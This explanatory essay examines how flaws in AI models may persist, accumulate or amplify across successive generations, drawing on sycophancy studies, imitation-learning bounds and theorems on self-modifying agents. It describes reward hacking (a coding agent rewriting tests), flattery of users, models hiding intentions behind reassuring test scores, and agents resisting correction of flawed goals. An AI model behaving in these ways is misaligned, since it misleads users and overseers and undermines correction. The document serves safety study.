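# Which kinds of AI imperfection compound across successive model generations

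## How one model shapes the next, and three ways it can be wrong

Companies that develop large AI models use each model to help make the next one. The older model writes text for the newer one to learn from, grades its answers, and writes much of the software that trains it. A flaw in the older model can therefore pass to the newer one in several ways, and whether it shrinks, stays the same or grows depends partly on what kind of flaw it is.

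All of this happens at once with Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. When Anthropic introduced Claude's constitution, which describes how the company wants the model to behave, it said that Claude uses the document to write conversations and responses and to rank possible responses, and that all of this material can train future versions. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a recent version, lists synthetic text and preference data in the training corpus, and some of the synthetic data came from Anthropic models that are not on the market. By May 2026 Claude was also writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Two things make the question of compounding pressing in 2026. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, puts the chance that a model will fully train its own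 successor by the end of 2028 above 60%, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. Anthropic also warns that today's rare cases of misalignment (behaviour at odds with what the makers intend) could compound along the way.

Each model in such a chain is a generation, the whole chain is a lineage, and the next model in it is the successor.

### Training terms

Training begins with pretraining, in which developers have the model predict each next fragment, or token, in an enormous body of text. After each prediction, they adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the right token slightly more likely. Claude Opus 5 was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens, including those from later stages of training. Fine-tuning continues the process on a much smaller set of chosen examples, often requests paired with good answers, and turns a model that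 only continues text into one that responds to people.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts instead of copying supplied answers. Something scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) describes a cycle in which the model repeatedly generates samples and uses the reward to improve the distribution they come from. The model therefore trains on its own outputs even within a single generation.

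For a maths problem, the score can come from comparing the model's answer with the known one. A letter of condolence has no known answer, and people cannot read millions of drafts. Developers therefore ask judges to compare pairs of answers, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer the judges would prefer. They then use the reward model's scores in place of the judges' decisions.

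Synthetic data is training data that a model wrote. Anthropic's alignment researchers, for instance, have trained base models on model-written documents, including fictional stories, imitations of ordinary pretraining text, and pieces about who Claude is. Distillation, which often relies on such data, trains one model to imitate the outputs of another model or a slower system. The company Recursive used it on Flint, a coding model small enough to run on a laptop. According to Recursive's *Introducing Flint*, the model lost some accuracy when its weights were compressed, so the company trained the compressed version to imitate the uncompressed one on sample responses. The compressed version then scored within 0.7 points of the uncompressed one across the company's benchmarks.

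In self-play, a system trains by competing against copies of itself in games or other tasks. A chess program can train this way without a human opponent, but it still needs the rules of chess to determine who won.

### Data, judgement and design

An older model can influence its successor by three routes. The most direct is training data, when the successor learns to imitate text the older model wrote. It also picks up any wrong date or pet phrase in that text unless someone filters it out, because training rewards matching all features of the text, including those the developers did not notice.

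On the judgement route, the older model's scores determine what the successor learns. TDWI (2026) describes how this works in constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic has used since 2023. A model generates pairs of responses to the same prompt, a separate model decides which response better follows a set of written principles, and these ratings train a reward model that guides further reinforcement learning. The judge can influence the successor without writing any of the text it learns from. If the judge favours long answers, the successor will become long-winded even if the judge's own answers are short.

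One model can also hold both roles. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tests a procedure in which a model answers a prompt, scores its own answer from 0 to 5 against a rubric, and then trains on answers tagged with those scores. Model judges also affect what people believe about a model. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, and a Claude model judged which attempts succeeded.

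The newest route is design, in which the older model chooses methods, writes training code and runs experiments. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* reports that engineers used early versions of that coding model to debug its own training, manage its deployment and diagnose its test results. At Recursive, an automated research system helped develop nearly every part of Flint and searched for its architecture. *PostTrainBench* (2026) tests how well agents do this kind of work. It gives an agent a base model, one processor, internet access and ten hours, but no starter code or training data. The agent must build a training pipeline that raises the model's score on a chosen benchmark. If a model acting as referee detects that the agent trained on the test questions or swapped in a different model, the agent gets only the base model's score.

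When a model helps design its successor, it can introduce flaws unlike anything in its own behaviour. If it writes a buggy data filter or misreads an experiment, the successor may be bad at something the older model does well.

This route is limited at present. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) assesses Claude Opus 5.5 as still far from substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers, and reports that internal measures show no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. According to Anthropic's account of its own work, the largest remaining gap is in choosing goals, which people still do.

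### Three kinds of error

Suppose a passenger asks a taxi driver for the quickest way to the station and arrives late. The driver may have wanted the quickest route and known the streets, but taken the main road without considering a side street that would have saved ten minutes. This is an optimisation error, or search error, which is a failure to find or choose the best action by the agent's own standards. Or the driver may have thought a bridge was open when the city had closed it. This is a world-model error, a false or missing belief about how the world, the task or another model behaves. Or the driver may have known the quick route and taken the long one to earn a higher fare. The AI counterpart is a value error, a difference between what the system pursues and what its makers want it to pursue.

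A test that Anthropic repeats with every model it releases probably shows an optimisation error in AI. The model gets code that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. The older model had the same goal and the same checks but did not find the much faster versions that were possible. Some of that shortfall may be due to missing knowledge rather than poor search.

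World-model errors are often more mundane. A coding model whose training data ends in the spring may call a library function that the library's developers removed in the summer. The model's goal is right, and the program is otherwise sound.

A coding agent shows a value error when it can't fix a program and instead rewrites the tests so that the broken program passes. It is pursuing passing tests rather than the working software its makers wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

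Here, words like "pursue" are shorthand for whatever in the network steers its outputs towards some results, and words like "believe" for the picture of the world on which those outputs depend. They aren't claims about an inner life. Anthropic similarly lists mistaken beliefs and flawed values as separate reasons why people must be able to correct current models. Formal work on agents that modify themselves adds a fourth, separate kind of error, a planning horizon that is too short.

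### A hard case: flattery

We can tell the three kinds apart in the taxi example because the story includes the driver's thoughts. Nobody has such an account for a language model, so it is harder to tell which kind is behind sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of the truth.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company began to withdraw the update three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes part of the company's explanation, which was that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that the changes weakened the primary reward signal. This explains where the flattery came from, but not what the training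 had produced. The model may have come to pursue approval, which would be a value error. It may have pursued the user's good on the false belief that flattery helps people. Or it may have accepted the user's own view as an answer and stopped searching for a better one.

These explanations predict different things. If the model's goal is approval, it should flatter less when the user will never see the answer. If a mistaken belief is the cause, good evidence against that belief should change the behaviour. If the model stops reasoning too soon, giving it more time or telling it to weigh the alternatives before answering should help.

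Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested whether four frontier models would answer differently if the user would not see the reply. They took factual questions that the models answered correctly and added a user's claim that a particular wrong answer was right. They told the models in some prompts that the user would see the reply, and in others that only an independent grader would. In both cases, they said that the score depended only on factual correctness. The false claim shifted the answers away from the correct ones by a similar amount in both cases, which is evidence against the view that the models were seeking the user's approval.

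Shapira and colleagues then changed who made the claim. An apparently credible outside source swayed the models far more often than the user did, and its influence grew when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. They infer that the models treat the user's word as evidence and give it too much weight. That would be a world-model error, though a different one from the belief that flattery helps. Part of the user's influence remains unexplained, because an unsupported claim swayed the models more when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party.

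The test with the private grader can miss a flaw in the model's values. Training that rewarded agreement over many conversations could have produced a model that pursues agreement for its own sake, whoever is reading. That model would give the same answers in both conditions.

*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) offers some evidence against the simplest form of the idea that models stop searching too soon. The researchers trained small predictors on the internal activity of reasoning models. At the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, the predictors could foresee agreement with the user only slightly better than chance, with accuracies of 55 to 68%. Accuracy rose by 8 to 18 percentage points as the reasoning went on. Agreement built up during the search, so more thinking won't necessarily prevent it. The optimisation reading is still consistent with these results if the model searches badly,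 spending its effort on building a case for the first suggestion.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied three small open models in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*. In one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, the user's stated opinion begins to affect the computation around layer 12, while the model retrieves an answer only from layer 17 onwards. The opinion travels through a small set of attention heads, which are components that carry information from one part of the text to another. Switching these heads off removed most of the false agreement and barely reduced accuracy on plain questions. The model had the right answer available, but the opinion diverted its retrieval. This fits poorly with the idea that the model settles on the truth and then conceals it to please the user. But when the user merely asks "Are you sure?", a different set of heads suppresses the correct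 answer the model had already given.

If developers misdiagnose a flaw, their fix can do harm. Shapira and colleagues set 1,000 of the billions of weights to zero in each of two small open models. The change reduced false agreement, but it also made the models less willing to accept true corrections from reliable sources, a loss that accuracy on plain questions would not reveal. The frontier models showed the same pattern with their weights unaltered. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, but it adopted a more credible source's suggestion only 27% of the time, compared with 98%. A developer who trains flattery out of a successor without checking whether it still accepts true corrections may get a stubborn model.

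The same researchers found no consistent evidence that agreeing with users about facts shares a mechanism with overpraising their work or validating their moral views. The GPT-4o update often validated users, so results from multiple-choice questions may not explain its behavior.

Behaviour alone often cannot settle such cases, and Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann explained why in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). Their argument was about human preferences, but it applies to any agent. They split an agent into a reward function R, which defines its goal, and a planner p, which turns R into a policy π, the actions that an observer sees. A planner that always picks the best action for R behaves exactly like one that always picks the worst action for −R, so an observer cannot distinguish the two agents by their actions, even though their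 goals are opposite. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) expresses this as the inequality H(R, p) > H(π), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Someone who knows the policy completely is still uncertain about the goal and the planner behind it.

Watching the agent in many more tasks does not necessarily help, and an observer who acts on a wrong guess about the goal can do almost arbitrarily badly on the true goal. Knowing the planner does help, because the observer can deduce R from p and π together. A passenger who knows that the driver has an up-to-date map and never overlooks a street can conclude from the late arrival that the driver wanted a higher fare.

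## What it means for an error to compound

Whichever kind of error a model has, it affects later models only to the extent that they inherit it. Two numbers give a first picture of this. The pass-on factor, a, is the share of one generation's error that reaches the next. The fresh error, b, is the new error that each generation adds. If e(n) is the size of the error in generation n, then

e(n+1) = a·e(n) + b

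The equation only defines terms and is not a finding about AI models. In a real lineage, a and b would probably change from one generation to the next, and some flaws, such as flattery, have no obvious unit of measurement.

An error persists if it stays the same size, which happens when a = 1 and b = 0. If a = 1 and b is positive, the error accumulates, because each generation adds a little more. If a is above 1, the error amplifies, because each generation enlarges what it inherited. If a is below 1, the error self-corrects, because the inherited part shrinks with each generation, and the total levels off at b/(1−a). People use "compound" for both accumulating and amplifying, although an amplifying error eventually grows much faster. The table starts from a perfect first model, e(0) = 0, and adds b = 1 in every generation.

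| Pass-on factor a | Error after 3 generations | After 10 | After 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 6.5 | 9.6 |
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| 1.5 | 4.75 | 113 | about 383,000 |

After three generations the rows are still close together, and a developer with noisy measurements might not be able to tell them apart. The pass-on factor also determines how much the first model matters. On its own, an initial error of 10 shrinks to less than 0.01 after ten generations if a is 0.5, but grows to 577 if a is 1.5.

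### Harm and direction

The size of an error is different from the harm it does. A billing program that rounds every invoice up by one cent costs customers $10 over a thousand invoices and $10 million over a billion, but the error is still one cent per invoice. Similarly, an error in a model's values that stays the same size across generations (a = 1 and b = 0) can do more harm as models become more capable.

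How far a lineage drifts also depends on whether the new errors all point the same way. If a judge favours long answers, each generation may become a little wordier than the last, and 100 steps of size 1 add up to a distance of 100. Accidental differences between training runs are as likely to push one way as the other, so they partly cancel. The lineage's typical distance from the start then grows with the square root of the number of steps, which gives 10 after 100 generations. The average displacement across many such lineages stays at zero, but a developer has only one lineage, and it will usually have moved away from its starting point.

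### The survival argument

A common argument for worrying about long lineages considers only whether alignment survives, not how large the errors are. If each handover from a model to its successor preserves alignment with probability p, then n handovers preserve it with probability p^n, which approaches zero as n grows for any fixed p below 1. With p = 0.99, the chance after 50 handovers is about 61%. In a similar calculation reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*, Jack Clark estimates that an alignment technique with 99.9% accuracy drops to roughly 95% after 50 generations and to around 60% after 500. To have a 95% chance of getting through 500 handovers, a lineage would need a failure rate of no more than about one in 10,000 per handover.

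This calculation treats the handovers as independent, but successive handovers will often use the same training method. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the method is sound and never loses alignment, and a 50% chance that it has a hidden flaw that loses alignment in 2% of handovers. The first handover still succeeds with probability 99%. But the chance of getting through 500 handovers is slightly over 50%, compared with less than 1% (0.99^500) if they were independent, because the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the method is sound. p also doesn't have to stay constant. If the chance of failure starts at 1% and falls tenfold at every handover, the chance of ever failing stays below 1.2%.

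The argument also depends on a lineage never recovering. Suppose instead that an aligned model has a 1% chance of producing a misaligned successor, and a misaligned model has a 10% chance of producing an aligned one, perhaps because the developers notice and repair the fault. The chance that the current generation is misaligned then levels off at about 9%. In the recurrence, where e(n) is the chance of misalignment, a is 0.89 and b is 0.01. Without recovery, a is 0.99 and the chance of misalignment approaches 0.01/0.01, or certainty, so a pass-on factor below 1 does not by itself keep the error small.

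Some evidence suggests that recovery is possible. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes an experiment in which Claude autonomously trained models to do better on public benchmarks for common alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy. Such repairs depend on someone detecting the failure. According to The Decoder, Clark warns that models could produce reassuring test scores that hide their real intentions, and that current systems already recognise when people are testing them. Anthropic warns of compounding but also considers it possible that future models will find alignment solutions that people have missed. It adds that people may be unable to build tools that would show which is happening.

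The last premise is that alignment is either intact or lost. The GPT-4o update made a model more flattering without making it wrong about everything, and a successor could inherit some of that flattery or none. If Clark's figure of 99.9% means that a technique gets 0.1% of behaviours wrong, about 40% of behaviours will be lost after 500 generations only if each generation fails on a fresh random selection. If every generation fails on the same behaviours, the loss stays at 0.1%. The all-or-nothing premise fits better if there is a point of no return, such as a degree of misalignment beyond which a model starts to resist correction.

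### The same argument about generated text

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist and prominent critic of language models, makes a similar argument about single answers. Each token a model writes becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next. If each token has a probability ε of being an error that nothing later can repair, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1−ε)^n. At ε = 1%, this probability halves about every 70 tokens, as Miranda (2026) calculates in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*. The formula assumes that errors are independent, which LeCun has acknowledged is a strong assumption, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025). In April 2026, however, he still regarded the language-model approach as essentially a dead end (Brown University, 2026).

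Models can now do much longer tasks. Anthropic says that in March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take people about four minutes, and that two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take them 12 hours. The formula could still hold if the error rate per step fell about 180-fold, but the models may also have become better at catching their own mistakes. In the discussion of *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, one participant points out that a model reasoning step by step can write down a wrong estimate and then revise it, so the chance of error can go down as the text gets longer.

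In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) object that tokens do not all matter equally. They cite studies in which only 5 to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and propose that correctness depends mainly on these key tokens. If each of an answer's 1,000 tokens has a 1% chance of ruining it, the answer has about a 0.004% chance of being right. If only 90 tokens carry that risk, the chance is 40%. Arbuzov and colleagues also hypothesize that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length of the text, in which case reliability would no longer decay exponentially. This is in tension with their description of the share of key tokens as stable, because with a stable share the decay would still be exponential, only slower.

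The paper's account of what happens after a mistake is more useful for thinking about model lineages. Most slips, such as an odd choice of synonym, have no effect on what follows. But after a mistake on a key token, the later tokens are consistent with the mistake, so the result is fluent but false. A lineage could go wrong in the same way if one generation chose a bad reward model and later generations built on it competently.

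Miranda suggests testing LeCun's premise directly by fitting two statistical models to data on success at different lengths. In one, errors are permanent, and in the other, the system has some chance of recovering at every step. Miranda expects which one fits better to depend on whether the language model works with a verifier, such as a proof checker, that rejects a bad step and lets the language model try again.

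### What imitation learning adds

Robotics researchers have precise results on how mistakes lead to more mistakes. In imitation learning, a program called the learner copies an expert's actions, for example by learning to steer from recordings of a good driver. The recordings mostly show the view from the middle of the road. Once the learner drifts towards the edge, it sees things that were not in its training data and is likely to make another mistake.

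Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that if a learner errs with probability ε in the situations the expert meets, it makes at most T²ε more mistakes than the expert over T steps. The bound grows with the square of the task's length because the first mistake can happen at any of the T steps and can lead to mistakes on up to T later ones. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10 mistakes, compared with an expected 0.1 if no mistake led to another. This is a worst case, but for some problems the number of extra mistakes does grow this fast.

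*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger, a method in which the learner acts and the expert gives the right action for every situation the learner reached. The researchers add these corrections to all the earlier data, train a new learner on the whole set, and repeat. Mistakes still accumulate, but each one no longer sets off a string of others. After enough rounds, at least one of the learners has an extra cost of roughly uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations that the learners themselves reach. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If one wrong turn can ruin the rest of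 the task, u can be as large as T, and the extra cost can again grow with the square of T.

Later work shows that the rate also depends on the setting. With continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel, error can grow exponentially with task length even in systems that look harmless, according to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025). With discrete tokens, the growth is at most polynomial. The same paper found that plain imitation avoids compounding if the expert's examples cover a wide enough range of situations. For discrete actions, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites a result by Foster and colleagues that changing the training objective alone may remove the penalty for longer tasks. Still, *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) measured errors building up in text from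 earlier language models, and found that perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts the next token, did not reveal the build-up.

In all this work, T counts steps within a task, so none of it gives a growth rate across generations. But the mechanism does carry over, because an error can change the situations in which later decisions are made. A low error rate in familiar situations therefore doesn't guarantee a low error rate later. A model that passes every test its developers thought of may design a successor that faces situations nobody tested.

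DAgger is a little like a lineage, because each learner produces the situations on which the next one trains. Errors need not build up from round to round, because an expert outside the lineage supplies all the correct answers. If each learner also supplied the answers for the next, the proof would no longer apply.

### Von Neumann on machines that build machines

The mathematician John von Neumann was already thinking about generations of machines in the 1940s. In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), he argued that machines above a certain threshold of complexity can build machines as complex as themselves, or more so. Below that threshold, each machine builds a simpler one and the line degenerates. This decline seems natural, since a machine has to hold both the plans and the equipment for whatever it builds.

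Von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine includes a description of the machine. The machine follows this description to build its offspring, and also copies it, without interpreting it, into the offspring. An error in copying the description therefore reaches all later generations. According to *From Idea to Reality*, von Neumann wanted changes to be heritable so that the machines could evolve to solve real problems, rather than just reproduce in the trivial sense that even crystals do.

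The threshold is a reason to think that AI models can produce successors at least as capable as themselves, but it gives no reason to expect those successors to keep the same aims. A single change to a machine's description could improve its abilities and also change what it does with them.

Von Neumann's other result, in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), shows how redundancy can keep errors from accumulating. If a signal passes through 100 gates in a row and each gate flips it with probability 1%, the final signal is wrong about 43% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. If every gate instead takes a majority vote of three independent copies of the signal, its output is wrong only when at least two copies are wrong or the gate itself fails. The error then stays near 1% however long the chain is. With enough redundancy,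 designers can push the whole system's chance of failure towards zero, as Leverentz and Thomas (2018) explain in *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms*.

The parts must be good enough for this to work. In the three-copy scheme, if gates fail more than one time in six, voting cannot stop the signal from decaying into noise. According to *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units*, von Neumann was unhappy with the general result because acceptable reliability required better neurons than real brains could be expected to have. Correction must also continue throughout the computation because, as Gács (1986) notes, stored information decays unless the system actively maintains it.

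For a vote to work well, the errors must also be independent, or nearly so. Shared causes of failure make a vote less useful, though they can improve a lineage's odds of surviving many handovers, as in the example of the training method that is either sound or flawed. Arbuzov and colleagues report that slips in reasoning tend to vary between a model's attempts at a question, while gaps in its knowledge produce the same failure every time. Majority voting among copies of a model can therefore remove some optimisation errors, but not a false belief that all the copies share.

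## What a formal model of self-modifying agents proves

Unlike von Neumann's gates, a model that designs its successor or a program that can rewrite its own code influences what replaces it. A small mathematical literature studies such agents. One of its results shows that, under its assumptions, the loss from an optimisation error can grow exponentially with time, while the loss from an error in values or beliefs stays below a fixed bound.

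### A perfect agent that can rewrite itself

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) starts from the usual model of reinforcement learning. At each step the agent takes an action and the environment responds with an observation. The history is the record of all actions and observations so far, and a policy is a rule that picks an action for every possible history. The agent also has a belief, which gives the probability of each next observation, and a utility function, which scores every step between 0 and 1. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less, so utility at step t counts γ^(t−1) times as much as utility at step 1. An agent that scores 1 at every step forever collects a total of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), which is 100 if γ = 0.99.

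Everitt and colleagues let the agent modify itself by giving every action two parts. The first is what the agent does in the world, such as a chess move, and the second is the name of the policy that will choose the next action. To stay as it is, an agent names its current policy. The agent chooses a name rather than the policy itself because histories now include choices of policy, which makes the set of all policies too large to be the set of options. In another version of the model, the agent chooses its next utility function instead.

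Whether this ability does damage depends on how the agent evaluates the future. Suppose an agent plays chess through a text interface, and a bug lets it submit a command that sets its own utility to 1 in every situation. A "hedonistic" agent scores each future with the utility function it will have by then, so it submits the command and has no further reason to win. An "ignorant" agent assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its actions whatever it does now, so it is indifferent to the command and might submit it by accident. A "realistic" agent scores the future with its present utility function and accounts for how its new policy would act. It predicts that its successor would not try to win, so it does not submit the command.

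Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts as a perfect optimiser, every policy it later adopts chooses actions as good, by the original utility function, as those the original policy would have chosen. At each step, if the next policy were worse in some situation that could arise, switching to it would have lower expected utility than keeping the current one, and a perfect optimiser never takes an action with lower expected utility than another. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that an optimal agent won't change its utility function if it modifies itself only for a strict gain. The later theorem also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily, and it makes precise the informal argument that agents preserve their goals.

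The theorem assumes that the agent optimises perfectly and knows what each modification will do. It also assumes that the agent's utility function and belief are modification-independent, which means that they depend on what happened in the world and not on which policies the agent named along the way, so nothing rewards or punishes the rewriting itself. Everitt and colleagues measure success by the original utility function, so the agent will keep any mistake in that function and resist anyone who tries to correct it. The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess agent tampering with the program that reports who won, because that changes the world, not the agent.

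### Four imperfect agents

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) keeps this model but drops the assumption that the agent is perfect. The work is partly motivated by indirect self-modification, such as an AI influencing the development of a future AI. It defines four agents, each with one fault.

An ε-optimiser has the right utility function, belief and discount factor, but makes optimisation errors, so its choices may fall short of the best expected utility by up to ε. The other three agents optimise perfectly, but what they optimise or predict is wrong. A misaligned agent has a value error, meaning that its utility function differs from the correct one by at most ε in every history. An ignorant agent has a world-model error, so the probability it gives to any set of next observations is off by at most ε. An impatient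 agent has a discount factor γ below the correct one, γ*, so its planning horizon is too short.

Tětek and colleagues then ask how much each agent can lose at step t, defined as the most utility that anyone could still obtain from that point on minus what the agent will obtain. They value this loss as of step t, without discounting it back to the start. The table gives the worst case for each agent. The top three rows use γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, so the most an agent can obtain is 100.

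| Fault | Largest possible loss | At the start | After 500 steps | After 917 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation error | min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ)) | 0.01 | 1.5 | 100 |
| Value error | 2ε/(1−γ) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Belief error | 2/(1−γ) − 2/(1−γ(1−ε)) | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| Discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.999 | about (2γ*^k − 1)/(1−γ*), where k = −1/log₂γ | 867 of 1,000 | 867 of 1,000 | 867 of 1,000 |

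### Why the optimisation bound grows

To prove the bound, suppose the agent's expected loss from step t onwards, compared with the best it could do, is δ. Discounted to the first step, that loss is γ^(t−1)δ. The agent is an ε-optimiser at the start, so its total expected loss is at most ε. Therefore γ^(t−1)δ ≤ ε, which gives δ ≤ ε/γ^(t−1). The loss also can't exceed 1/(1−γ), the most discounted utility the agent could get. With ε = 0 the bound is zero at every step, which gives a shorter proof of Everitt and colleagues' theorem.

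This is only an upper limit, so Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that nearly reaches it. Its world has two actions, one that always scores 1 and one that always scores 0, and the environment always gives the same response. The agent starts with policy π₁, which selects π₂ as its successor, which selects π₃, and so on. Each policy chooses the action that scores 1 until a set time, and the action that scores 0 from then on.

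With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the first 917 policies can act perfectly and all later ones can fail completely. Losing everything from step 918 onwards reduces value by 100 as judged at step 918, but by only 100 × 0.99^917, or about 0.0099, as judged at step 1. That is just within the tolerance of 0.01.

The bound's pass-on factor is 1/γ, or about 1.01 per step, so the bound doubles every 69 steps. No policy in the chain makes the fault worse, although the growth looks like that of an amplifying error. The date of the failure is fixed, and the loss grows only because that date gets closer, as the present value of a debt rises until it falls due.

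The bound holds on average over possible futures, so in an unlucky one the agent can lose nearly everything much sooner. Suppose a rare first observation, with probability ε(1−γ), leads to a policy that fails forever. With the same numbers, this happens in one run out of 10,000, and the agent loses 99 units as judged at step 1. The expected loss is only 0.0099, so the agent is still an ε-optimiser.

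### Why the other bounds stay the same

Agents with the wrong utility function, belief or discount factor still optimise perfectly, so they have no reason by their own standards to adopt a worse policy. They keep acting on the same slightly wrong belief or goal. In the terms used for lineages, the error persists, with a = 1 and b = 0.

The value-error bound has a factor of 2 because the agent can overrate the policy it chooses and underrate the best policy, each by up to ε per step. If one action is worth 1 and another 0.98, but the agent's utility function assigns 0.99 to both, the agent may choose the worse action every time. It would then lose 0.02 per step, which adds up to 2 over the discounted future.

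A belief error of the same size can do far more damage, because small errors accumulate within a forecast by the same formula as in LeCun's argument about generated text. If each prediction can be off by 1%, the chance that the forecast has diverged from reality can reach 63% after 100 steps. In an example from Tětek and colleagues, a single accident permanently reduces utility to zero. A careful action never causes an accident, while a careless one does 2% of the time. The agent believes that both carry a 1% risk, so it may choose the careless action every time. If it does, it collects about 34 units of utility on average instead of 100.

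The simulation lemma, a standard result of this kind in reinforcement learning, bounds how far an imperfect model of the world can distort an agent's estimate of future utility. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) tightens this bound to one that is exact in the worst case and rises less than proportionally with the error in the model. The bound for ignorant agents has a similar shape. If ε falls tenfold, to 0.001, the bound falls only from 99.5 to 18. A modest improvement to a poor world model may therefore improve the worst case only slightly.

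The impatient agent can lose most of the utility available to it. With γ = 0.99, it values the next 69 steps about as much as all the time after them. It may therefore choose full utility for 69 steps and nothing afterwards over nothing for 69 steps and full utility from then on. With the correct discount factor of 0.999, its choice is worth about 67 out of a possible 1,000, and the alternative is worth about 933.

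A bound that does not grow can still be very large. The optimisation bound, which does grow, takes about 527 steps to pass the value bound and about 916 to pass the belief bound. Tětek and colleagues show that if an agent has all four faults, its expected loss is at most the sum of the four bounds. Over a long enough run, any optimisation error, however small, can raise this sum to all the utility the agent could have obtained.

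The measure of loss covers how badly an agent will use the opportunities it still has, and leaves out those it has already destroyed. In the accident example, nothing is attainable afterward, so the agent's measured loss drops to zero. The bound on an error can therefore stay the same forever while the world gets steadily worse.

### What the growth depends on

The growth comes entirely from discounting. As γ approaches 1, so does the growth factor 1/γ, and the bound takes 693 steps to double with γ = 0.999, compared with 69 with γ = 0.99. In a task with a fixed end and no discounting, a late loss would count in full at the start, so it could never exceed ε. In workshop slides of the same name, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2021) attribute the problem to exponential discounting and ask for alternatives.

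The agent's failure at step 918 hardly matters under its own discounted objective, but it matters to people who give the distant future more weight. Designers could easily be in this position if they adopted discounting only because planning far ahead takes too much computation. So although the theorem is about an agent that optimises badly, the exponential loss also requires that the agent discount the future more heavily than its makers do.

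The agent also has to be near-optimal only when judged from the start. An agent with a tolerance of 0.01 can switch to a policy that will lose 0.0101, because discounting reduces that loss to 0.01 when it is judged from one step earlier. The new policy falls short of the original standard, and its successor can fall a little further short. If each policy instead had to come within 0.01 of the best when judged at its own step, the loss would never exceed 0.01, whatever the discount factor.

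Self-modification is not even necessary. Everitt and colleagues prove that for every self-modifying policy there is an ordinary fixed policy that takes the same actions in the world and collects the same utility. The chain of policies with a failure date is equivalent to one program that counts its steps, acts well 917 times and then fails forever. Tětek and colleagues say that an ε-optimiser without the ability to modify itself keeps its original guarantee. That is true if it must be near-optimal at every step, but a program with a step counter that only has to be near-optimal from the start can deteriorate in the same way. The theorem is therefore less about rewriting code than about how often anyone checks the agent afresh.​​ 

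less about rewriting code than about how often anyone checks the agent afresh.

All four results describe worst cases. Tětek and colleagues stress that not every ε-optimiser will perform this badly, though they find even a much slower exponential decline worrying. For errors of value and belief, they also work out what happens if the errors are random instead of arranged to do the most damage. With the same numbers, their examples give an expected loss of 0.5 for value errors and about 11 for belief errors, both still a substantial fraction of the worst-case loss. They give no such result for optimisation errors, so nobody has shown that an agent whose mistakes are accidental would deteriorate exponentially in this model.

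The low ceiling on value errors depends on the strong assumption that the agent's utility function is nearly right in every possible history. Reward hacking breaks this assumption, since a coding agent that rewrites its tests may score 1 for work whose real value is 0. With an error of 1, the formula bounds the loss at 200, but there are only 100 units to lose, so the bound guarantees nothing. Accuracy on average doesn't help much either, because a strong optimiser looks for the histories with the highest scores, and some of these may be where the score is most wrong.

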